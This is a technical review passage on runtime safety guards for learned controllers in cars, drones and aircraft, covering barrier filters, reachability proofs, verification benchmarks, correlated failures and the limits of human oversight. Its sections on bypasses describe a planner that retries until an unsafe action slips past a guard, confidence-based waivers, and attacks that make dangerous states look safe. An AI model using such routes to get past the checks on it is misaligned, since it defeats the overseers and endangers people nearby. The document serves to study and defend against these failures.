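If the learned controller commands braking at 2 m/s², the filter raises this to 3.75 m/s². If it commands 5 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged. At the same speed, the filter requires no braking when the person is at least 41.25 m away, and 5 m/s² at the edge of the safe set, 26.25 m away. The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. With α at 4 per second, the car could hold 15 m/s until the person was 30 m away, and the required braking would then increase more steeply.

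This calculation assumes that the car drives in a straight line on a dry road, the person stands still, nothing follows behind, and the filter receives exact values of d and v and recalculates continuously. It also assumes that the brakes respond at once, although h includes half a second for a delayed reaction. If the command given at 30 m took effect half a second later, the person would be 22.5 m away and h would have fallen to −3.75 m. The car could still stop by braking steadily at 5 m/s², because h already allows for that delay, but the proof that h stays positive would have failed. A full treatment would include the delay in the model and subtract a clearance from d, since this filter lets the car creep forward until its bumper almost touches the person.

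To build such a filter, engineers need the function h, the limits of the actuators, and equations for how each action changes the state. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) review the difficulties in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. If the action enters the equations linearly, as braking does here, finding the smallest correction is a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Otherwise the problem is much harder, and engineers have difficulty bounding its running time. Sometimes no permitted action meets the condition. In the illustration, this would happen on a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², because the filter needs 5 m/s² at the edge of the set. Finding a valid h for a complicated machine with limited actuators is still an open problem.

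### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates every state a system could reach from a given set of starting states. It suits cases where engineers know the state only within limits. Suppose the person is between 28 and 32 m away and the car's speed is between 14.5 and 15.5 m/s. Even the worst combination, 28 m at 15.5 m/s, gives h = 0.23 m, so the car is certainly in its safe set. If the car holds its speed for 0.1 s, the distance could be anywhere from 26.45 to 30.55 m. The worst case is then h = −1.32 m, so a guard that uses reachability would reject the action.

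The true set of reachable states is usually curved, and software encloses it in a simpler shape, such as a box. The box also includes states that the machine cannot reach, and the next step of the calculation starts from the whole box. This "wrapping effect" can make the calculated set grow until it touches an obstacle that the real machine would miss. More flexible shapes reduce the growth but take longer to compute.

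Engineers can also work backwards from the harmful states to find every state from which no action avoids them. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set. This calculation gets much harder as the number of variables grows. If a computer divides each variable into 100 steps, a car described by distance and speed has 10,000 combinations, while a drone with 12 variables has 10²⁴.

Jäger and colleagues do most of the calculation before the robot moves. Their delivery robot's state has only two variables, its sideways distance from the path and its heading error, yet analysing one backup controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop. The robot then looks up whether its predicted state is recoverable. This decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, within a 50 ms control cycle.

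### Proofs about a neural controller in its loop

Reachability analysis can also show that a learned controller needs no correction from certain starting states. Each action changes the network's next input, so a proof about a single output isn't enough. The verifier starts with a set of possible states and bounds the network's outputs for all of them. It then bounds every state the machine could reach while carrying out those outputs, and feeds the new set back into the network. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the machine stays safe from every state in the starting set for the period analysed.

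The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems runs an annual competition for such tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the July 2026 results for four tools on 12 benchmark systems. In one of them, a network controls a car that follows another at about 30 m/s, initially 79 to 100 m behind. The leading car brakes suddenly, and the tools must prove that the gap stays above 10 m plus 1.4 seconds of travel for the next five seconds. All four tools proved this, the fastest in 0.12 s. Results for three of the tools on this and other tasks were:

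| Task of the network | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a braking car | 6 | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Drive round an obstacle (ordinary training) | 4 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Drive round an obstacle (set-based training) | 4 | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
| Bring a drone to a set height | 12 | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | undecided |
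| Keep a model aeroplane within limits | 12 | refuted, 7 s | refuted, 6 s | refuted, 2 s |
| Approach another spacecraft slowly enough | 4 | undecided | no result | undecided |

The obstacle task suggests that developers can make a controller easier to verify by training the network on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points. This set-based training cut CORA's time by a factor of about 180. A refutation is also useful because it includes a starting state from which the controller fails.

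In one benchmark, a network advises the pilot of an aircraft descending towards another about 130 feet below. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart in height for ten seconds. At an initial descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, the advice maintains this separation even if the pilot always picks the worst permitted acceleration. At 22.5 feet per second, it does so only if the pilot picks the middle of the permitted range, and at 25.5 the tools found violations even with that choice.

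The verdicts depend on details of the model. Three tools proved that a network swings a pendulum into its target range in time, but a fourth, immrax, refuted that claim. The first three model the motor as holding each command for 0.05 s, while immrax models the network as updating the command continuously. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents CLIPPER, a verifier that analyses the machine only at fixed time steps. On fixed-step versions of the 2025 benchmarks, CLIPPER settled an aeroplane problem and an attitude-control problem that CORA left open. However, its analysis does not cover the machine's behaviour between steps.

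These systems are still small. No network has more than a thousand neurons or 12 inputs. The largest network in the 2026 competition for isolated networks has 138 million parameters. The starting sets can also be tiny. JuliaReach could verify the drone only after shrinking the range of each uncertain variable to a hundredth of its width. Sasaki and colleagues report that the verdicts have hardly changed since 2025, though JuliaReach has become faster. The controllers also receive the machine's state directly, so the proofs don't cover the cameras and detectors that a real car would need.

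### Taking over from fighter pilots

Fighter aircraft have flown with a guard for more than a decade, although the untrusted controller there is a human. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

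*Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably from an earlier date. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn and the aircraft dived. The system began the recovery, and the student woke up and completed it. Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reported on 2 December that Lockheed Martin would supply the system for Israel's F-16s, and according to Aviation Week, the US Navy is about to fit it to two of its jets.

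The saves are persuasive evidence, since an unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have died. But they don't give a success rate, which would also require counting the crashes that the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory says 98% of such crashes are preventable. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the test team completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. Even if all of them succeeded, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 0.2% on the failure rate per recovery, and that bound would apply only to dives like those in the tests.

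A guard can also intervene when it isn't needed, which testers call a "nuisance fly-up". Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that pulled up early would disrupt their missions and give them a reason to override it. Air Combat Command therefore requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes a final low-level test flight over Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada to check for nuisance fly-ups. Outsiders can count the lives the system has saved, but published rates of nuisance fly-ups in regular service are hard to find.

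Auto GCAS has an easier problem than a car's safety filter would. Mountains don't move, and engineers know the aircraft's performance well. A map also gives the locations of the obstacles, whereas a car has to find pedestrians with its own sensors.

### When the model is wrong

A proof about a safe set applies to a mathematical model of the machine. Jäger and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of its path while they injected steering faults, and a backup controller took over when the predicted state was no longer recoverable. They varied how far ahead the monitor looked:

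| Look-ahead | Largest deviation, simulation that matches the model | Largest deviation, simulated circular path with wheel slip | Largest deviation, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | – | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | – | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | – | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

A look-ahead of one control step was enough in 4,000 runs of the matching simulation, as the theory predicted. On the real robot it failed badly, because the model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. The more realistic simulation suggested that 0.5 s would be enough, but the real robot left the permitted strip three times in 129 interventions. With 0.75 s it stayed inside the strip in all 70 interventions, which by the 3/n rule is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4%.

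They then let a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot around an urban course, with a look-ahead of 0.6 s. Over three runs, the guard intervened about once per run, for at most about a second, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. This is a good result for a learned controller on real hardware. However, they chose the look-ahead by experiment, so the original proof no longer covers the guard they tested. Jäger and colleagues propose including wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits in the offline analysis, which would slow the analysis but make the proof match the real robot more closely.

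A safe set can also omit part of what the operator wants. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty route commands that made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run short of fuel. A Simplex guard against collisions detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no guard. A monitor that also predicted checkpoints, restricted areas and fuel raised the completion rate to 73%. The comparison is somewhat unequal because only the second monitor was given the mission's rules, but a guard can enforce only the requirements that engineers write into it.

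### Over-caution and chattering

Looking further ahead and using a smaller safe set to allow for model errors both make a guard safer, but they also make it intervene earlier. In the matching simulation, the backup for Jäger and colleagues' robot took over at an average of 0.41 m from the path, although the limit was 1 m. One reason is that a single safe set has to cover every bend the robot might meet. Jäger and colleagues therefore calculate separate sets for different curvatures and use only those that apply to the path ahead. They also give the guard two backup controllers, one that can recover from larger errors and one that drives faster. Adding the faster one moved the average takeover point only from 0.41 to 0.44 m.

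Chattering is rapid switching between controllers, or rapid correction and release by a filter, near the edge of a safe set. It wears out actuators and makes the ride rough. In the braking illustration, the Simplex backup brakes fully and raises h by 3 m each second. If the monitor returns control as soon as the next step looks safe, the learned controller may release the brakes, and h falls by about 14 m each second. The car would then brake and release every few tenths of a second.

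The usual remedy is hysteresis, setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. If the car's monitor waited until h exceeded 5 m, the brakes would stay on for about 1.2 s and the car would slow to 8 m/s before the learned controller regained control. The pendulum's guard did the same by waiting for the index to fall from 1 to 0.1. A wide gap between the two thresholds prevents chattering but keeps the better controller switched out for longer. In Jäger and colleagues' simulations, moderate changes to the return threshold made no systematic difference to their robot, probably because its recoverable region extended well beyond the threshold.

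Another remedy is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the backup more weight as the system nears the edge of the safe set. This makes the motion smoother, but a mixture of two safe actions can be unsafe. If one controller would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, an equal blend steers straight into it. Engineers therefore have to prove that the blend itself is safe, which Jäger and colleagues consider harder than certifying a switch.

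## Whether a verified guard can make an unverified AI safe

Engineers can verify a Simplex backup or a safety filter far more thoroughly than the neural network it limits. The hope is that verifying the guard is enough, so that the machine is safe whatever AI it runs. The argument has four premises:

1. Every action passes through the guard.
2. The guard's rule admits only safe actions.
3. The guard's estimate of the true state is accurate enough.
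4. A safe fallback is always available.

If all four premises are true, safety does not depend on the AI. Developers could then retrain or replace the AI without repeating the safety argument, which is a large benefit when new versions appear every few months. The reasoning is valid, so any doubt must be about the premises.

### Trusting the guard or trusting the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby call reliance on a simple guard the "dependability" perspective. Engineers have to understand the guard completely but don't have to explain how the neural network works. The methods have a track record because engineers developed very similar methods for using commercial software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

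*SafetyNet* (2021) provides some experimental support. It adds a fallback layer that checks the trajectories of a learned driving planner and replaces unsafe ones. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95%, and collisions were close to zero regardless of how mature the planner was. The car also drove more cautiously, with 29.5% more passive behaviour.

Under the "trustworthiness" perspective, developers seek justified confidence in the AI itself through careful training, testing and analysis. One example is AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety argument about a learned component while developing it. The best argument for this perspective is that a guard acts late and crudely. For example, a simple guard brakes hard at the last moment, when an AI with good perception could have noticed the danger early and slowed down gently. An AI that behaves well in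 general may also help with hazards that the guard's designers never listed. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome such work but hold that it does not amount to assurance, which requires a justified upper limit on how often the system fails.

Unless the guard is perfect, safety also depends on the quality of the AI. Suppose a guard fails in one of every 1,000 dangerous situations. It will fail about once in 100,000 hours if the AI creates such a situation every 100 hours, but only about once in 10 million hours if the AI creates one every 10,000 hours.

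### Bypasses and missing rules

A guard can't block a command that reaches the motors without passing through it. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) states the conditions under which a guard's guarantee holds for any AI, including that no such route exists. The paper also describes a less obvious bypass, a rule that waives the safety check when the AI reports high confidence. An AI that always reports high confidence would never be checked. The guard can safely use the AI's suggestions to narrow the set of permitted actions, because narrowing the set cannot add an unsafe action.

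The guard's rule also has to cover every relevant hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an American study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, and a guard against forward collisions addresses only some of these. Some hazards involve no collision. San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders, and these would not have triggered a collision guard.

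### A planner that can try again

Many planners generate several candidate actions and submit another when the guard rejects one. Wan and colleagues show that this can defeat a guard that tests each proposal separately. Suppose each test wrongly admits an unsafe action 5% of the time, every proposal is unsafe, and the tests err independently. The chance that the guard admits at least one unsafe action in k tries is

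1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. The planner doesn't have to be designed to deceive the guard. It only has to keep trying until a proposal passes.

The result depends on how the errors are related. If all the tests err together, perhaps because they use the same wrong distance reading, the chance stays at 5% however often the planner tries. If no two tests ever err together, it is 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. Wan and colleagues therefore conclude that a 5% error rate per proposal does not guarantee a 5% error rate for the action the machine finally carries out. They don't claim that retrying always increases the risk.

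Their remedy is to have the guard compute the whole set of permitted actions at once, and to limit the probability that this set contains even one unsafe action. This works even against the worst possible planner, which has access to both the true state and the guard's set and picks an unsafe action whenever the set contains one. If the set contains none, the planner can only pick a safe action or trigger the fallback. The probability that this planner gets an unsafe action past the guard is therefore exactly the probability that the set contains one. No other planner can exceed that probability, so the limit holds for every planner.

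In the braking illustration, the car travels at 15 m/s and estimates that the person is 30 m ahead, with an error of at most 2 m in 95% of cases. The barrier condition described under control requires braking of at least 3.1 m/s² if the true distance is 32 m, and at least 4.4 m/s² if it is 28 m. The guard permits only braking between 4.4 and 6 m/s², which meets the condition at every distance in this range. It rejects 3 m/s² every time the planner proposes it. The permitted range contains an unsafe command only if the person is closer than 28 m, and the probability of that is at most 5% however many commands the planner proposes.

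Over a whole trip, Wan and colleagues limit the probability of a safety violation to

Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + …) + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the range the guard allows for. Each ε is the probability that the guard computes the set wrongly at one decision. η covers the risk left over from the design stage, including the risk that the fallback fails. Every ε is zero if the guard computes its set by a fixed rule without random sampling and engineers have proved the rule correct. The remaining statistical risk during operation then comes from the state estimate.

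It is hard to make Γ small. Engineers need an error bound that holds for the whole trip. A 95% bound at each moment is not enough, because at ten decisions a second the 5% risks add up to 100% in two seconds, and the limit becomes meaningless. The bound also has to hold for every planner, so the AI again affects the guarantee. Conformal bounds assume that new situations resemble those in which engineers measured the errors. A new planner may drive faster or pass closer to parked cars, and the perception errors may then be larger. Wan and colleagues warn that bounds calibrated on one planner's trips do not automatically hold for another's. In a car that uses cameras, replacing the planner may therefore require new evidence about the guard, even if the guard's code is unchanged.

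### A drone's guard and a car's guard

Bloomfield and Rushby compare a drone with a self-driving car. The drone counts as safe if it stays inside a permitted block of airspace, or "geofence". Conventional navigation can determine its position, and conventional guidance can turn it back at the boundary. Neither needs machine learning, so engineers can verify the whole guard in the classical way. Bloomfield and Rushby call such systems "assuredly guarded".

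Even this guard depends on an estimate of the drone's position. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes filters for keeping small drones apart when satellite navigation degrades, which tighten their limits to allow for the worst position within the uncertainty. In a hypothetical case, a drone that needs 20 m to turn back and has a position error of up to 5 m must start turning when its estimated distance to the fence is 25 m. If interference raises the error to 50 m without warning, the drone may already be 25 m outside the fence when the guard acts.

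Deliberate interference with a guard's measurements is worse than random error. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control of mobile phone networks, argues that existing guarantees assume the monitor's error is either zero or random. Engineers can estimate how often random errors will make a guard fail. But an attacker who controls the measurements may be able to change the failure "from a rate into a discontinuity" by making every dangerous state look safe.

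A car's guard has a harder task than the drone's because it has to find people and vehicles, which generally takes machine learning. Some guards check the planner's actions against safe-distance rules but use the same list of detected objects as the planner. If the detector misses a pedestrian, both the planner and the guard treat the road as clear. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a shared map or camera stream can also cause this kind of common-cause failure. *The Safety Shell* (2023) tested driving designs in simulation with two channels, each with its own model of the surroundings. Collisions increased when both models had the same flaw.

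A car could instead have a simple guard without learned perception, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking. Engineers could verify it, but it would miss many dangers and might brake abruptly for harmless objects. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but had no effect on sideways collisions at intersections. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes combining both kinds of perception. A voter compares several AI models and excludes those that disagree strongly with the rest, and a separate path with rule-based perception is the fallback.

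Engineers can also use a learned guard and keep track of its errors. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents a filter that adjusts its switching rule based on its past errors in predicting safety. In the long run, the filter misjudges its own uncertainty no more often than a limit set by the user. Huriot and colleagues call this a "soft" guarantee. It does not rule out a collision on any particular trip, since it limits only the long-run rate of misjudgements. In simulations, the filter had fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

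Sometimes it is easier to change the machine's task than to build a better guard. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus that runs on an isolated track instead of a shared road. Its guard would not need sophisticated perception, but the operator would have to build the track and keep people off it.

### States that no guard can tell apart

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every guard, learned or not. In the braking illustration, suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s in fog that limits its view to 20 m. If the road is empty, holding the speed is safe. If a person is standing 27 m ahead, the car has to brake at once. Let β be the probability that the guard blocks "hold speed" when the road is empty, and α the probability that it admits "hold speed" when the person is there. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the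 two states give to any one observation or set of observations. It is 0 if the guard's observations do not distinguish the states at all and 1 if they always do. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The guard's decision depends only on its observations, so the probability that it admits an action can differ between the two states by at most δ. If the guard admits "hold speed" with probability 1 − β on the empty road, it must admit that action with probability at least 1 − β − δ when the person is there.

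If the camera images are the same in both states, δ is 0. A guard that lets the car continue on 90% of empty foggy roads will then also let it continue towards at least 90% of hidden people. If δ is 0.3, a guard that lets the car continue towards only 1% of hidden people has to stop it on at least 69% of empty foggy roads. Better software can't overcome this limit, because it applies to every use of the same observations. Adding a radar can help because it provides new observations, which may increase δ.

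Under the theorem, a car can still drive safely in fog. Engineers can rule out the dangerous state in advance, for example by fencing the road to keep people off it. The guard can also restrict the car to actions that are safe in both states, or hand over to the fallback if no such action exists. The car in the illustration avoids the dilemma if it has already slowed to 12.7 m/s, as in the earlier fog example.

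### A fallback that is always available

When the guard rejects an action, the machine has to do something else instead. *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a safety filter needs besides a correct calculation: fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation fails. An old estimate can invalidate the guarantee even if it was accurate when measured.

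Wan and colleagues assume that engineers have certified the fallback separately. This is plausible for a drone that can turn back into empty airspace. The assumption is harder to justify for a car, since full braking is dangerous when a lorry is close behind, and the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian during its programmed pull-over. The guard also has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still work, as the Simplex switching rule requires.

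### Diversity and defence in depth

Because learned perception is hard to avoid in a car's guard, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using several safeguards. These should be built differently so that they are less likely to fail together (diversity), and arranged so that one can act when another has failed (defence in depth).

Nuclear power plants usually combine the two. A control system runs the plant efficiently and safely. If the plant moves towards the edge of its safe range, a limitation system brings it back while the plant keeps running. If the plant crosses a safety limit, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Engineers rely on the shutdown system alone to meet the plant's safety targets. The limitation system is still valuable because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

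Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for cars. Suppose the main AI detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency backup can't classify the object, so it would brake hard at the last moment. A separate AI safety system with its own perception could treat the box as an unknown obstacle and change lanes earlier. The backup would then act less often, which makes its abrupt braking more tolerable. Engineers would base the safety claim on the backup, so they would need only modest confidence in the AI safety system.

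As the earlier rain example showed, engineers cannot just multiply the miss rates of two sensors. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains why the same usually applies to the failure probabilities of two safety systems, even when separate teams build them. Some situations are harder than others. If one system fails, the situation is more likely to be a hard one, so the other system is more likely to fail too. The joint failure probability is the product plus a covariance term, which measures how far the same situations are difficult for both systems. Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers can't expect to run out of hard cases, because new ones seem to keep appearing as they examine more situations.

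Mobileye, which makes driving systems for cars, presents a theorem about a design in which a guardian checks the output of a primary system and the car uses a fallback if the guardian rejects that output. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three parts fail. If each fails with probability ε and the failures are independent, the probability of a wrong result is at most 3ε², or three in a million when ε is one in 1,000. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) makes the weaker assumption that two sensors fail together at most c times as often as independent sensors would. In the earlier example of a camera and a lidar in the rain, c would be about 80. Measuring c directly requires observing joint failures, which takes much of the testing that multiplying failure probabilities was meant to avoid.

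BMW's first Level 3 driving system lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified version of its design. A "comfort channel" does the ordinary driving. Three simpler channels, based on camera, lidar and radar respectively, check the distance to obstacles, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two of them request it. The safety argument therefore does not depend on the comfort channel, but it still depends on machine learning because the three simpler channels use neural networks to track objects.

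In a numerical example, Werling and colleagues suppose that the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. From these counts they estimate miss rates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about

(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3)/1002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing the combined system directly would take about 100,000 failure-free encounters to support the same estimate, so assuming independence reduces the testing by a factor of 100.

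A rare shared cause of failure could make this estimate far too low. Suppose some condition blinds two of the sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000. This alone adds 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, about nine times the calculated figure, and 1,000 test encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case. Werling and colleagues give the example of rain, which shortens detection distances and makes the road slippery at the same time. Their full method measures the effect of such conditions on a test track and includes them in a simulation. They advise keeping even a weak influence in the model if it affects several channels.

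Littlewood and Rushby identify a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on no more than one in every 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults. Engineers can multiply the probability that the primary system fails on a demand by the probability that the secondary system has any design fault, because whether the secondary system has a fault does not depend on how hard a particular demand is. The calculation assumes pessimistically that a faulty secondary system fails whenever the primary one does.

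For example, if the primary system fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the secondary system has a fault, the product is 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for causes common to both systems, such as a mistake in the requirements. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value, which brings the total to 2 × 10⁻⁵. The multiplication also assumes that the assessor's doubts about the two systems are otherwise unrelated. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, covers cases where these doubts are related. For instance, an assessor who sees the primary system fail a test may start to doubt the requirements for both.

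This method could suit a drone with a simple geofence guard. It doesn't help with a car whose guard uses a learned detector, because engineers already know that the detector misses some people. The probability that the guard has a fault is then 1, so including the guard doesn't improve the formula's result. The guard may still prevent most collisions, but engineers have to test how often it works in the situations where the main AI fails to establish how many.

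## Human oversight: what a supervisor can detect and prevent

When a guard can miss a hazard, developers often name a person as the remaining safeguard. Whether a person can fill that role depends on the hazard. A plant operator who would easily catch a slow leak has no chance against a pipe that bursts within a second, so engineers have to examine oversight one hazard at a time. A person oversees a system effectively, with respect to a given hazard, if they meet five conditions:

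1. They notice that something is wrong.
2. They understand what is happening.
3. They decide on a response that would help.
4. They can act in time to prevent the harm.
5. They have the authority to act.

A supervisor who fails to meet any one of these five conditions will not prevent the harm. If they meet each condition 90% of the time, given that they have met the ones before it, they prevent the harm in only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of cases. People who claim that a human in the loop makes a system safe are assuming that all five conditions are met.

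### Five jobs with different weak points

"Human in the loop" can refer to several jobs that have little in common:

| Job | What the person does | Typical weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | Watches the road while the car drives, and takes over without being asked | Noticing, and acting in time |
| Remote assistant | Answers questions from a car that keeps driving itself | Understanding a scene from afar, and answering when many cars ask at once |
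| Remote driver | Steers and brakes from a control centre | Acting in time over a network |
| Plant operator | Watches many readings and corrects the process | Noticing the alarm that matters |
| Holder of an emergency stop | Stands near a machine and can halt it | Acting in time, with only one action available |

The German Aerospace Center's page *Remote Driving* defines remote driving as direct control of a vehicle from a distance. Germany has had a legal framework for it since December 2025. A remote assistant only supplies information or advice. In early 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other American developers of driverless vehicles described their remote assistance in letters to Senator Edward Markey. All seven wrote that the vehicle's own software normally does the driving. Tesla's staff may also drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped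 car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training by then.

### Noticing rare events

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem with human oversight. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask a person to check that the automation works. They also leave that person the tasks they could not automate, which tend to be hard. The person's manual skill fades for lack of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

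She also drew on Norman Mackworth's vigilance research from the 1940s. Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps and to report the occasional double step. Over two hours, they missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. The double steps came every few minutes, whereas a driver supervising a good driving system may wait weeks for an event that needs a response.

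Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with monitoring systems that check for hands on the wheel or track the driver's gaze with a camera. In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 driver-assistance systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. In an IIHS study published that year, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for more than 12,000 miles and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. The number of warnings that escalated fell by 64% after the first week, apparently because the drivers had learned when to respond to the reminders rather than because they watched the road more.

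When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it listed 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash had been looking away from the road.

Since July 2026, new cars in the European Union have had to include a distraction warning. Above 50 km/h, it must alert a driver who has looked away for 3.5 s. The car in the braking illustration covers 52.5 m in that time, so it would hit the person 30 m ahead before the warning sounded. Driver monitoring can discourage long periods of inattention, but it can't prevent a collision that happens within a few seconds of the driver looking away.

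### Seeing a hazard without understanding it

A driver can look straight at a hazard and still not respond. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers on a test track supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for about half an hour, then failed to react to a stationary car or a bag in its lane. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, so a gaze camera would have classified them as attentive, but 21 of 76 (95% interval roughly 19% to 39%) crashed while looking at the object. The drivers had apparently come to expect that the car would cope, although the researchers had told them about its limits.

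Remote assistants can misjudge a scene too. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that this case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt seems justified for this kind of question. A car can reject a suggested path that would hit a cyclist it has detected. But a car that asks whether a bus is signalling presumably can't tell from its own perception, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Asking two assistants the same question would catch some slips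 but would double the work.

### Takeover time

If a supervising driver has to react instead of the car in the braking illustration, and takes 2.5 s, the stopping distance becomes

15 × 2.5 + 18.75 = 56.25 m.

The car reaches the person at full speed, half a second before the brakes act.

A takeover time of 2.5 s is not pessimistic. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies and found a mean of 2.72 s. Drivers with a phone or tablet in their hands took longer. In many of these studies, a tone or other takeover request alerted the drivers, so they didn't have to notice the problem unaided.

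In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues warned 32 people in a driving simulator to take over from the automation either 5 s or 7 s before they reached an obstacle. Those given 5 s decided sooner but generally responded worse. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) removed the time pressure and let 26 people in a simulator resume control when they felt ready. The median time they took was 4.6 s without another task and 6.1 s with one, and individual times ranged from about 2 s to 26 s.

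An engineer therefore has to plan for slow drivers as well as average ones. If the driver took 6.1 s to respond, the car in the illustration would need about 110 m to stop. UN Regulation 157, which covers motorway systems that let the driver look away, gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 15 m/s, the car would travel 150 m in that time. A takeover request can work for the end of a motorway or approaching rain, but the car has to handle a pedestrian on its own.

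### What remote staff can do in time

Network delay further slows a remote driver's response. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 ms to its American centres and 250 ms to those abroad. Waymo doesn't use remote drivers, but a driver on such links would face a round trip of 0.3 to 0.5 s. In that time, the car in the illustration would travel 4.5 to 7.5 m, more than its whole margin of 3.75 m. At 10 mph, the limit for Tesla's remote driving, a car travels only 2.2 m in half a second.

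The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard that sets a maximum delay for remote assistance. A limit would matter less there than for remote driving, because remote assistants don't prevent imminent collisions. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, the car braked by itself.

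The NTSB reports that the car was travelling at 17 mph and that an assistant in Michigan called emergency services after the impact, then directed the car to the kerb. Surve and colleagues note that remote staff in the Cruise case could not intervene before the pull-over ended.

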